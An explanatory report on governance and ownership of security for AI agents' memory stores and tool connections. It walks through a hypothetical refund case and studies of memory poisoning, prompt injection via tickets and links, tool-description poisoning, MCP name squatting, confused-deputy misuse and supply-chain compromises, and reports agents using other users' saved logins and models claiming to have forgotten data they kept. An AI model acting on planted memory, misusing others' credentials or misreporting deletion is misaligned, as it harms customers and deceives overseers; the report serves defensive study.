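# Who is responsible for the security of an AI agent's memory and tools

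## What agent memory and tools are, and what it means to own a risk

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using other software to look things up or to act. It differs from a simple chatbot mainly in having memory and tools. Agent memory is information that the agent stores and later reads back into the model's input. Tools are the functions and outside services that the agent can call, for instance to search a customer database or send a payment. Attackers can target both. Prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction, can make an agent misuse a tool immediately. Memory poisoning, which is the insertion of false or hostile content into the agent's memory, can affect what the agent does weeks later.

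Responsibility for securing an agent's memory and tools is hard to assign because several companies are involved in each. One firm trains the model, another may run the memory store, and others publish the tools. The organisation that deploys the agent has its own engineers, security staff and business managers, each of whom sees only part of the system. Governance documents often require somebody to own the resulting risk without specifying who. Deciding who that should be requires understanding how developers build agents and what it means to "own" a risk.

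### One request, step by step

The term "agent" has no agreed definition, but most accounts list similar parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them, along with controls and logs for the whole system.

A worked example in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, shows how several of these parts work together. A user asks for help answering a customer service ticket. The application passes the request to the model with a list of available tools and the standing instructions (the system prompt) that define the agent's role and limits. When a developer switches the memory feature on, Anthropic's interface adds a line to those instructions telling the model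 to look in its memory directory before doing anything else. The model cannot open files itself, so it outputs a structured request to view the directory. The application carries out the request and returns a listing of two files, one containing customer service guidelines and the other refund policies. The model then requests the guidelines, the application returns the text, and the model uses it to help with the reply.

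Other tool calls work the same way. If the ticket asked for a refund and the agent had a payments tool, the model would output the tool's name and the payment details. Ordinary software would then make the payment and add the result to the model's input for the next step. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write this loop as a = π(o, m, Q). The action (a) depends on what the agent currently observes (o), what it has retrieved from memory (m) and the task (Q), and π is how the model turns these into a decision. Anyone who can change what memory returns can therefore change what the agent does, even if the model and the task stay the same.

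### What counts as memory

The word covers several kinds of stored text, which sit in different places and have different authors.

Session context is the information available to the model during one task: the conversation so far, tool results and intermediate notes. The application or platform that runs the agent holds it, normally only until the session ends. Long-term memory lasts from one session to the next. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, since Hu and colleagues treat both as uses of a single store, and a note made during a task becomes long-term memory if the system keeps it. In the scheme they describe, the system saves information without anyone telling it to. It picks out what looks useful from tool results and other material, merges it with what it already holds, and later retrieves the entries that seem relevant.

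Agents' long-term memory can be stored in different places. Anthropic's memory tool leaves storage to the developer's own application, and Anthropic tells developers that the safeguards on it "are your responsibility". Docker's *Memory Tool* writes by default to a database file on the machine where the agent runs. AWS's *Add memory to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent* describes a managed service that automatically extracts preferences and facts from conversations. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies fourteen research systems, of which three keep memory only in the model's working input, five use a single database, and six spread it over two or more storage engines.

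Shared memory is long-term memory that several agents, or one agent serving many people, can read. AWS gives the example of a team of supply-chain agents that share memory to coordinate inventory levels. When Claude works in an organisation's team channels, Anthropic makes memory from public channels available across the workspace, so an answer to the analysts can include a decision the data engineers recorded. Shared memory usually sits in the same kind of database as other long-term memory, and access settings determine who can read each entry. Someone other than the database's operator may control those settings. According to AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory*, the customer decides how to separate entries by user and session.

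Instruction files contain standing instructions in plain text, such as the project notes that a coding agent loads each time it starts. People usually write these files and keep them in the project's code repository, but an agent with permission to edit the repository can edit them too.

Document retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches passages from a body of documents and adds them to the model's input. The documents stay in the organisation's file systems, usually with a search index alongside. Zhou and colleagues separate RAG from memory because retrieval typically only reads from a fixed collection, whereas a memory system also writes, updates and discards information. IMDA counts information from external knowledge sources as memory. A rule that tells a company to "secure agent memory" therefore covers its document library under IMDA's definition but not under the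 narrower one. The narrower definition is more useful for assigning owners, because a document library generally has an owner already, while a store that an agent fills by itself may not.

### Tools, connectors and MCP

For each tool, the model receives a short text that gives the tool's name, what it does, and the inputs it expects. The model uses this text to choose among tools. Permissions determine what the agent can do with a tool. For example, the same database tool might allow an agent only to read records or also to change them. IMDA calls the resulting range of possible actions the agent's "action-space", and distinguishes it from autonomy, the agent's freedom to decide its own steps.

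A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service, such as a mailbox or a ticketing system. It normally handles the sign-in and gives the agent tools for using that service. Developers once wrote a custom link for each pairing of application and data source, and Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to replace that work with one open standard. Since December 2025 the standard has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. By July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

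MCP connects a host to one or more servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It keeps the full conversation, decides which servers to connect to, and enforces consent. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it receives only the information it needs. The host communicates with each server through a component called a client. It requests the server's list of tools, shows the list to the model, and sends the server any call the model selects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use them without a person choosing each one. It adds that a human "should" be able to refuse a call, which is a recommendation, since technical standards use "must" for requirements.

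The July 2026 version of MCP also removed sessions from the protocol, so servers now handle each request independently. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, stores it under a reference number that the model passes back each time. A tool's publisher can therefore hold data that an agent relies on between steps but that the agent's operator would not think of as memory.

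### The companies involved

IMDA's framework divides those involved with an agent into six parties. The model developer trains the model. The platform provider supplies the environment where others build and run agents, often including the memory store. The system provider, or app developer, combines the model, memory and tools into a working agent. Tool providers publish or host the tools, including MCP servers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. End users are the people, inside or outside that organisation, who interact with the agent or rely on its output.

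One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. IMDA first distinguished platform providers from system providers in the May 2026 revision, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The distinction matters here because the company that hosts a memory store is often not the one that decides what an agent may write there.

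### Four meanings of responsibility

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that data governance developed around a record "with an owner, a location and a lifecycle", while agents, which continuously generate, remember and act on information, produce a different kind of object. Answers about who owns that object are confused partly because "responsible" can mean four things.

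Owning a risk can mean doing the work of controlling it. The person or team that runs a particular safeguard, such as a filter on what enters memory, is that safeguard's control owner. Owning a risk can also mean being accountable, which is having to explain and answer for the result, whoever did the work. In a case study that IMDA published, PwC Singapore separates the two for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. An internal team called the AI Factory designs, maintains and monitors the software, a technology risk team advises on controls, and specialists check the drafts. The "use case owner", who builds none of the software, remains accountable for the agent's responsible use.

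No safeguard removes all risk. The risk owner is the person or body with the authority to decide whether the organisation will accept what remains, spend money to reduce it, or avoid it by not using the agent. This authority is separate from accountability, since a manager can be accountable for an agent's results but lack the power to switch it off. IMDA asks "organisations" to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but leaves each one to choose which person or committee decides.

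Legal liability means that a court or regulator can order a person or company to pay or to act. It comes from statutes, contracts and negligence law. A company's internal chart of duties does not settle who is liable, though a court might treat it as evidence. A contract can require one company to cover another's losses, but it does not usually take away the rights of an injured outsider.

Many organisations record duties in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and roles across the top. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it afterwards). Each task usually has exactly one accountable role, so that nobody can shift the blame to a colleague. For the task "remove false entries from the agent's memory", a chart might mark a platform engineer as responsible, the head of customer operations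 as accountable, the security team as consulted and the finance team as informed. RACI has no letter for liability or for the authority to accept a risk. A chart can include a supplier, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to do anything unless a contract also requires it.

The cloud shared responsibility model divides security work between a cloud provider and its customer. The provider secures its buildings, hardware and core software, while the customer secures its own data, user accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine must update the operating system itself, whereas a customer that subscribes to a finished application leaves nearly everything except data and user access to the provider. Agent memory varies in the same way. A developer who uses Anthropic's memory tool runs the storage, but a customer of AWS's managed memory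 does not. The model sets out which safeguards each company runs, but not who inside the customer's organisation is accountable for the customer's share.

### What a governance gap is

An organisation has a governance gap for a particular risk when no one has both a written duty to manage that risk and the means to do so. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

In some organisations, no document mentions the risk. A company's policies might cover databases, laptops and email without mentioning what an agent writes to its own memory. A general rule that every data store must have an owner would cover agent memory if the company counts it as a data store, so people can disagree about whether the policies already cover the risk. The company can fix this by adding the risk to its policies or stating that the general rule applies.

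Some documents mention the risk but name no owner. For example, a policy may say that "memory poisoning risks must be managed" without assigning the duty to a role, or may assign it only to "the organisation" or "relevant teams". Someone with enough authority then has to appoint an owner, because describing the danger in more detail will not help.

A risk can also have an owner on paper who lacks the means to act. Those means include the power to change or stop the agent, enough information to notice problems, staff, and money. If a supplier runs the component, they also include a contractual right to make demands of that supplier. For example, a travel company might name its head of bookings as owner of an agent's memory even though only the platform provider can inspect the entries. An audit that checks only whether an owner is named would pass this arrangement.

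An owner who has the means to act but does nothing falls outside the definition. That owner has failed to perform a duty, and rewriting the policy would not fix the failure.

### The refund case

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these distinctions, a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The retailer's own software team built the agent on a vendor's platform, which also hosts the agent's long-term memory. The agent reads customer tickets through a connector published by a third company and pays refunds through a payments tool.

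A ticket arrives containing text written to influence the agent. After reading it, the agent stores a note in long-term memory that a certain customer is pre-approved for refunds, though nobody at the retailer has approved anything. Three weeks later, in a new session, the agent retrieves the note and pays 40 refunds of $120 each through the payments tool, $4,800 in all.

| Party | In the refund case |
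|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model the agent uses |
| Platform provider | The vendor, which runs the platform and hosts the memory store |
| System provider | The retailer, through its software team |
| Tool providers | The publisher of the ticket connector, and the company behind the payments tool |
| Deployer | The retailer |
| End users | Customers who send in tickets, among them the author of the hostile one |

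## How memory risks arise and why no team owns the store

The log of the session in which the agent paid the refunds contains only a request, a note from memory and a run of valid payments. The hostile ticket that caused them is in a log from three weeks earlier, under another task and possibly another customer's name, so an investigator who reads only the refund log will not find it. After an ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text and the harm would both appear in the same log.

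Safeguards built for single conversations therefore work poorly against attacks that span several. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted content in one interaction and an unrelated request triggered it in a later one. Even agents that resisted most attacks within a single interaction were vulnerable to these. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a safeguard at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that span several sessions. The main experiments described below are newer than those papers.

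### The life of a memory entry

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory entry into writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing and removal. Each stage has different risks, and the party able to prevent them changes as the entry moves through the stages.

Either the model saves a memory entry itself, or a separate program, often called a memory manager, extracts it from the conversation. In both cases, the agent can later treat a stranger's text as the user's own statement. The system provider is usually best placed to prevent this because it decides what the agent may save. The retailer's software team could have let the agent store delivery preferences but never approvals. If the platform vendor's memory manager extracts the entries, the vendor decides how well the program distinguishes a customer's words from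 an employee's. The model developer can also help by training the model not to save instructions it finds in documents.

A claim can gain authority when a storage system merges and summarises entries. Lin and colleagues describe tests by Mao and colleagues in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. "The customer says a manager agreed to a refund" could become "pre-approved for refunds". Whoever runs the store, in the retailer's case the platform vendor, can limit the damage by keeping each entry's source and date through every merge. If the vendor doesn't record the source, the retailer cannot later tell a manager's approval from a customer's claim.

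At retrieval, the system may give an entry to someone who should not have it. A shared store can return one customer's details while the agent is serving another, or give a support agent notes meant for the finance team. Permissions can also change after an entry is stored. If an agent takes notes from a restricted project folder for an employee who later leaves the project, the employee loses access to the folder but can still get the notes unless the system checks current permissions at each retrieval. The vendor has to supply a filter that makes this check, the system provider has to label entries so that the filter works, and the deployer has to pass on changes in staff roles. Lin and colleagues propose testing such a system by running the same history three ways, with the employee keeping access, losing it, or losing and then regaining it.

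Once a memory entry reaches the model, the model may act on it. Lin and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues showing that a prominent enough memory can override the user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. By this point, the remaining safeguards belong to the deployer and whoever built the tools. The retailer could require a person to approve refunds, although a rule that applied only above $500 would have missed all 40 payments of $120. The payments tool could reject any refund without a matching approval in the retailer's order system.

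Correcting a false entry also means correcting whatever the agent wrote from it. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues that the survey describes, removing the harmful skills an agent had learned recovered little of its lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills recovered more, though not all. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole store is simpler, but the retailer would lose three weeks of genuine notes and still not recover the $4,800. The restored copy might also contain data that a customer had asked the retailer to delete. Even a plain correction can fail. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service called MemClaw. Its near-duplicate filter could reject a new entry that contradicted an old one before the new entry reached the component that resolves contradictions.

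Deletion often leaves copies behind. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant a new door code. The agent saves the code as a fact, includes it in a summary of the day, and a week later uses the summary to write a profile entry. Deleting the original message leaves the code in all three places, and perhaps in the search index and last night's backup. In their largest test, a model wrote memories of ten long conversations. After ordinary deletion, someone with all the files could recover 70 of 71 secrets. They also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory package, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

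Their remedy encrypts each entry with a key that depends on everything the model saw when writing it, so destroying one key makes every memory derived from that entry unreadable. Nobody could recover any of the 71 secrets afterwards. But forgetting 1% of the messages also erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. An engineer who chooses how many messages each summary covers to save money therefore also affects how much memory the company loses each time a customer asks it to forget something.

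Current products delete memories neither completely nor precisely. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget, spread over 50 simulated dialogues. To pass, a system had to meet several conditions, including removing what the user named, keeping unrelated memories and resisting attempts to extract the deleted fact. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests. Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it, so users may not know that deletion failed. No single company or setting controls every copy. In ChatGPT, saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps each need separate deletion, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). A company with a legal duty to erase personal data may therefore need its vendor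 to delete backups and a tool provider to delete anything the agent passed on.

### What the experiments measured

Early results on memory poisoning need careful interpretation. AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, succeeded at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of records poisoned, but it assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. In 2025, an attack called MINJA avoided the need for direct access by planting records through ordinary questions, and Chu reports that it planted them successfully 98.2% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the MINJA tests largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticises a web-based attack that required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

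In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) assumed a weaker attacker, who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. They tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory on six models. In 200 of these, the false memory was meant to change what an agent would later do, such as how it used its tools. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 97.0% of these 200 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%.

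The researchers then mixed false memories with genuine ones and started new conversations. When the new task was related to the false memory, the system retrieved that memory 94–98% of the time, and agents acted on it in 60–89% of the evaluations where they received it. With attacks that failed earlier included, the success rate from document to action ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% on related tasks, depending on the model, and never exceeded 5.0% on unrelated tasks.

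These results point to more than one responsible company. The difference between models suggests that the model developer's training matters. The surrounding software matters too, since GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. A system provider can add warnings to the system prompt, but these gave uneven protection. The best-tuned warning reduced storage to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, it held the rate for false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

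Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live web products. They planted the memory 24 times each in ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 times in Kimi. They picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the weakness exists in live products but cannot be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) mainly studied defences, running 1,227 cases on ten models, five times each. Some cases used a single openly false memory entry. Others split the falsehood among several entries that looked harmless separately, or used an entry that mattered only during a particular task, such as a month-end report. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent's response matched what the attacker wanted.

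| Type of false entry | No defence | Check before storing | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, openly false | 45.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Split among several entries | 51.7 | 22.5 | 11.6 |
| Dormant until a certain task | 76.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 |
| All cases | 62.6 | 20.1 | 10.7 |

Checking an entry before storing it works well when the entry is plainly wrong at that moment, but less well when the harm depends on other entries or on a task that nobody has requested yet. The combined defences add a filter for unusual entries and give less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval. They reduce accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%, but they require control over both writing and retrieval, which a retailer on a managed platform may not have.

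A shared memory store can expose one user's data to another without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users in one store. For 84.7% of the apps that an agent needed, the store returned a login belonging to another user. Agents seldom used it. With the entries as first written, DeepSeek's model did so in at most 3 of 60 runs. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own login with somebody else's and left out the owner's name. All seven models then used the wrong login in at least 28 of 35 runs, and each changed the other person's account in some runs. In a separate paired comparison, naming the owner in each entry reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs, while naming the wrong owner largely restored it. The stress test doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but the paired comparison shows that whoever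 designs the entry format can prevent many of them.

### Two cases in deployed products

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using memory poisoning as marketing. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. The prompts were embedded in links, typically behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft saw attempts against several companies' assistants. It gave no success rate and said that effectiveness varied by product and over time.

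Microsoft says it protects Copilot with filters for known injection patterns, separation of users' instructions from outside content, monitoring, and controls that let users view and delete saved memories. It also says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work. It attributes the attempts to "legitimate businesses, not threat actors", without naming them, and does not say who should be responsible for a bad purchase based on a planted memory. Much of its advice leaves the work to customers. It tells users to inspect links and delete suspicious memories, and security teams to search email and chat for the telltale links. But users are a weak last line of defence, since Microsoft concedes that those who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it".

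The MemClaw study found a leak between agents. The service let customers restrict an entry to one agent or one group of agents, but when an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the service checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer. Margalit and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind MemClaw, traced the fault to the service's own code, and the operator fixed it during the study. Customers who had set every permission correctly would still have been exposed, and they could not have fixed the fault themselves.

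### Why each internal team misses part of the store

Even after a vendor makes repairs, the retailer still has to decide which of its teams should look after the memory. Companies divide this work differently, but five teams commonly have some claim to it, and each has good reason to think its own checks are adequate.

A data team will recognise the store as a database and check its access rights, backups and record formats. The false approval passes these checks because an authorised program wrote a correctly formatted record about a real customer.

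Operations staff are more likely to treat the store as a kind of log. They watch for errors and outages, which poisoning need not cause. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes one agent's saved preferences corrupting another agent's analysis while standard logs record only a successful tool call. Catching leaks would take different measurements. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests timing how long a system takes to clear its working memory after a session, and planting marker text in one customer's data and searching for it in output meant for others.

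The privacy team checks whether the company may keep personal data and can delete it on request. The refund note names a customer, so it falls within that review, but a privacy officer would not normally test whether the note can trigger a payment. A false entry about a supplier's bank account might contain no personal data, so it could escape this review. Privacy staff may also want data deleted promptly, which can destroy the evidence security investigators need to find out how a false entry got in.

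A product team treats memory as application state, the information a product needs to continue a task, and judges it by whether the customer's task gets finished. In experiments by So and colleagues, 29 runs passed the official success check while the agent was using someone else's account. In one of these runs, the agent used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted.

The AI team treats memory as input to the model and evaluates the model's answers. A test that starts with an empty memory cannot show what the agent will do after months of reading customers' tickets. The team also has a reason to let the agent save and retrieve freely. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that this improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more openings. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

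All five teams could truthfully report that their checks had passed on the day the agent paid the refunds. The retailer's general data policy might name the data team as the owner of every database, including the agent's memory, but that team cannot change what the agent writes or limit what it pays.

### Whether memory is just another database

A database administrator might object that none of this needs a new kind of owner, because companies already know how to separate customers' records, restrict access, log changes and restore backups. Some of the evidence supports this. In the pooled-login study, the only measure that eliminated the exposure was giving each user a separate part of the store. MemClaw's fault was an ordinary failure to check permissions, and Margalit and colleagues describe the problems of shared memory as "distributed-systems and database-consistency questions". The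 fact that memory can steer actions doesn't answer the objection, because ordinary records can too, as when a payroll table determines whom a company pays.

In a conventional refund system, a programmer decides which field authorises a payment and which employees may fill it in. Each value has a predictable effect that a tester can check. An agent's memory may have no such field. The model writes a note in ordinary language, sometimes from text supplied by outsiders, and later interprets it alongside whatever else it has retrieved. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory as "an input that shapes future behavior" rather than merely a log.

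The wording of a note can matter as much as the data in it. When So and colleagues changed only how the memory presented a wrong login, DeepSeek's model used the login in 31 of 35 runs with one wording and in none with another. A data format check would accept both versions. Gao and colleagues' tests show a related problem with falsehoods split across rows, since a reviewer checking one row at a time could reasonably approve each of them.

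Darapaneni and colleagues separate access control, which governs what data a program may read, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A data team usually has authority only over access control. It can reasonably own the storage, including separation between users, backups and deletion from the database. Someone who can change the agent's behaviour and permissions has to decide what a stored note may authorise.

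The retailer can narrow that decision by keeping approvals in its order system and having the payments tool check there before paying. Then no memory entry can authorise a refund by itself. This works because someone at the retailer already maintains an official record of approvals. It helps much less with the memories that Microsoft found marketers trying to plant, because companies rarely keep an official list of sources their assistants should trust. Without one, the agent has nothing to check those memories against.

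## How tool risks arise and why no party owns the connection

Keeping approvals out of the agent's memory would have stopped the 40 refunds, but the hostile ticket would still have reached the agent through the ticket connector. The connector fetched what a customer had written, as its publisher intended. A tool can therefore contribute to harm even if its code has no faults. The danger also depends on where the retailer found the tool, what rights the retailer gave it, and what else the agent can do with the results.

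### The life of a tool connection

A connection begins when someone finds a tool. The public MCP registry lets anyone publish a server under a name that other software looks up when installing it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026. An attacker can publish a look-alike with a name close to a real tool's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, calls this "squatting". *MalTool* (2026) describes attackers who word a tool's name and description so that users install it and agents then choose it. The retailer's software team can catch a look-alike by asking the ticketing company which connector is genuine. Popularity is a poor substitute for asking, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number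 of weaknesses in its code.

Once the team connects a server, its tool descriptions enter the model's input. The publisher writes these descriptions, and often only the model reads them closely. According to the joint guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an exaggerated description can lead an agent to pass over a better tool. A hostile description can also contain instructions, such as to read a password file before doing anything else. Researchers call this tool poisoning. The model receives all the descriptions together, so a poisoned one can change how it uses other tools.

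Someone must also give the tool access, by signing in or supplying a password. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email summariser that can also delete and send messages. Permissions tend to grow, because new features request more access and nobody withdraws the access that old features needed. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a database server whose code only read three tables, but whose setup instructions recommended a superuser account, which can do anything in the database. The publisher wrote those instructions, but the deployer decides whether to follow them.

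When the agent calls the tool, the service at the other end usually checks the agent's credentials but has no information about the person whose words led to the call. Someone with few rights can therefore get a trusted program to use its greater rights for them, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. In the refund case, for example, the customer had no right to issue refunds but the agent did. The joint guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

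Ma and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a reporting server that only needed to read data but held an administrator's credentials. Hostile text led the server to delete a table of names and email addresses, and the database logged a valid command from an authorised account. The deployer could have prevented the deletion by issuing a read-only account.

A tool's result can carry instructions as easily as its description can. The connector's publisher cannot sensibly remove everything in a support ticket that resembles an instruction, because honest customers also write instructions, such as "please refund my order". The system provider knows what the agent can do next and can prevent ticket text from triggering a payment.

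Finally, publishers change their tools. Reinstalling a local package can bring in a new version unless the user has fixed the version number. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour without the user installing anything. According to Kraishan, the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a description has changed. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

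Among servers that changed what they advertised, at least half first did so on the day they appeared, so a review at installation may be out of date the same day. Permissions can also become outdated. The joint guidance warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

### Why approving each tool does not approve the combinations

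A reviewer who approves ten tools makes ten decisions, but those tools form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, not counting different orders. The retailer might approve the ticket connector because it is read-only, and an email tool because it has no access to customer records. Together, they let the agent read one customer's details and email them to another customer.

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes two rules of thumb for spotting dangerous combinations. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without human approval should have at most two of the three. Both rules apply to the whole agent, so the publisher of one tool cannot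 tell whether a customer is following them.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can load and run. It defines the risk of a sequence of skills as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence during a given task and q is the probability that doing so causes harm. Someone who inspects one skill at a time cannot estimate either number, because both depend on the task and on the other skills.

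In one set of tests, Xie and colleagues paired a skill that only searches with one that acts on what it is given. The pairs caused harmful changes in up to 33.6% of runs, whereas single skills caused almost none. In another set, a security-checking skill endorsed a risky one, and the attack succeeded in more than 96.5% of runs on four of the five models. In a third set, advice that resembled an approval raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. Every scenario was built to contain a dangerous path, so these figures do not measure how often agents encounter one in ordinary work.

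Combining tools can cause harm even without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents that use six ordinary tools for a harmless request and infer sensitive information about the user that the task did not require. A calendar, a map and a shopping history might together reveal an illness that isn't recorded in any of them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes merging the policies of all the tools in a session into one set of controls. Somebody would still have to write a policy for each tool and decide what the merged set should forbid.

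### Three incidents

In September 2025, researchers exposed a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp, which Help Net Security describes as the first found in real use. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent users' data to an outsider. Help Net Security does not say how many victims there were. A company that inspected any of the first fifteen versions would have had good reason to approve it, and would have been harmed only if it accepted the next version without inspecting it again.

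In March 2026, attackers stole an access token for LiteLLM, an open-source package that developers use to send requests to many AI models. They got it through Trivy, a connected security scanner from the company Aqua Security. The token let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the theft to an attacker who abused an automated workflow in Trivy's project. They attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, while Help Net Security names an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) links the same exposure to malicious releases of a second package, telnyx. According to the report, such tokens stay valid for a long time, so a thief need not use one immediately.

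On March 24, the attackers used the LiteLLM token to publish two versions of the package that stole passwords and keys. PyPI removed them after 2 hours and 32 minutes and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The more widely quoted figure of nearly 47,000 comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted only the 46 minutes to 11:25 UTC, when FutureSearch believed PyPI had removed them. But the transcript in its *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows a FutureSearch engineer confirming at 11:58 that the package was still available, so PyPI's longer period is more credible. One company's automated systems may download a package many times, so neither figure gives the number of victims. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500.

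The engineer did not choose to install the malicious version of LiteLLM. The code editor Cursor launched an MCP server on the engineer's laptop that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the malicious release six minutes after its upload. The engineer's own project specified an older, safe version, but that setting did not apply to the MCP server. The credentials at risk included some in the file that configured the agent's tools. The engineer noticed only because a mistake in the malware overloaded the laptop.

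Five parties were involved in this path: Aqua Security, LiteLLM's maintainers, FutureSearch as publisher of the MCP server, the company behind Cursor, and the engineer. FutureSearch could have protected its users by making its server require one specific version of LiteLLM. Few publishers had done this. Of the 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 2,054 would have accepted a malicious version.

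LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM reported that on October 21, 2026, its release system still built, signed and published another malicious version. Because the release system had signed that version, checking the signature would not have alerted a customer.

### How common weak servers are

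Three studies from the second half of 2026 measure different weaknesses in MCP servers. Only the third, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested running servers.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with available code | Automated search for known weak patterns, corrected for false alarms found by hand | About 7.6% had a serious weakness |
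| Ma and colleagues | 254 public database servers | Comparison of the access that setup documents request with what the code does | 81.5% requested more access than the code appeared to need |
| Padilla | 414 servers reachable over the internet | Test requests to the running servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth, and the tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

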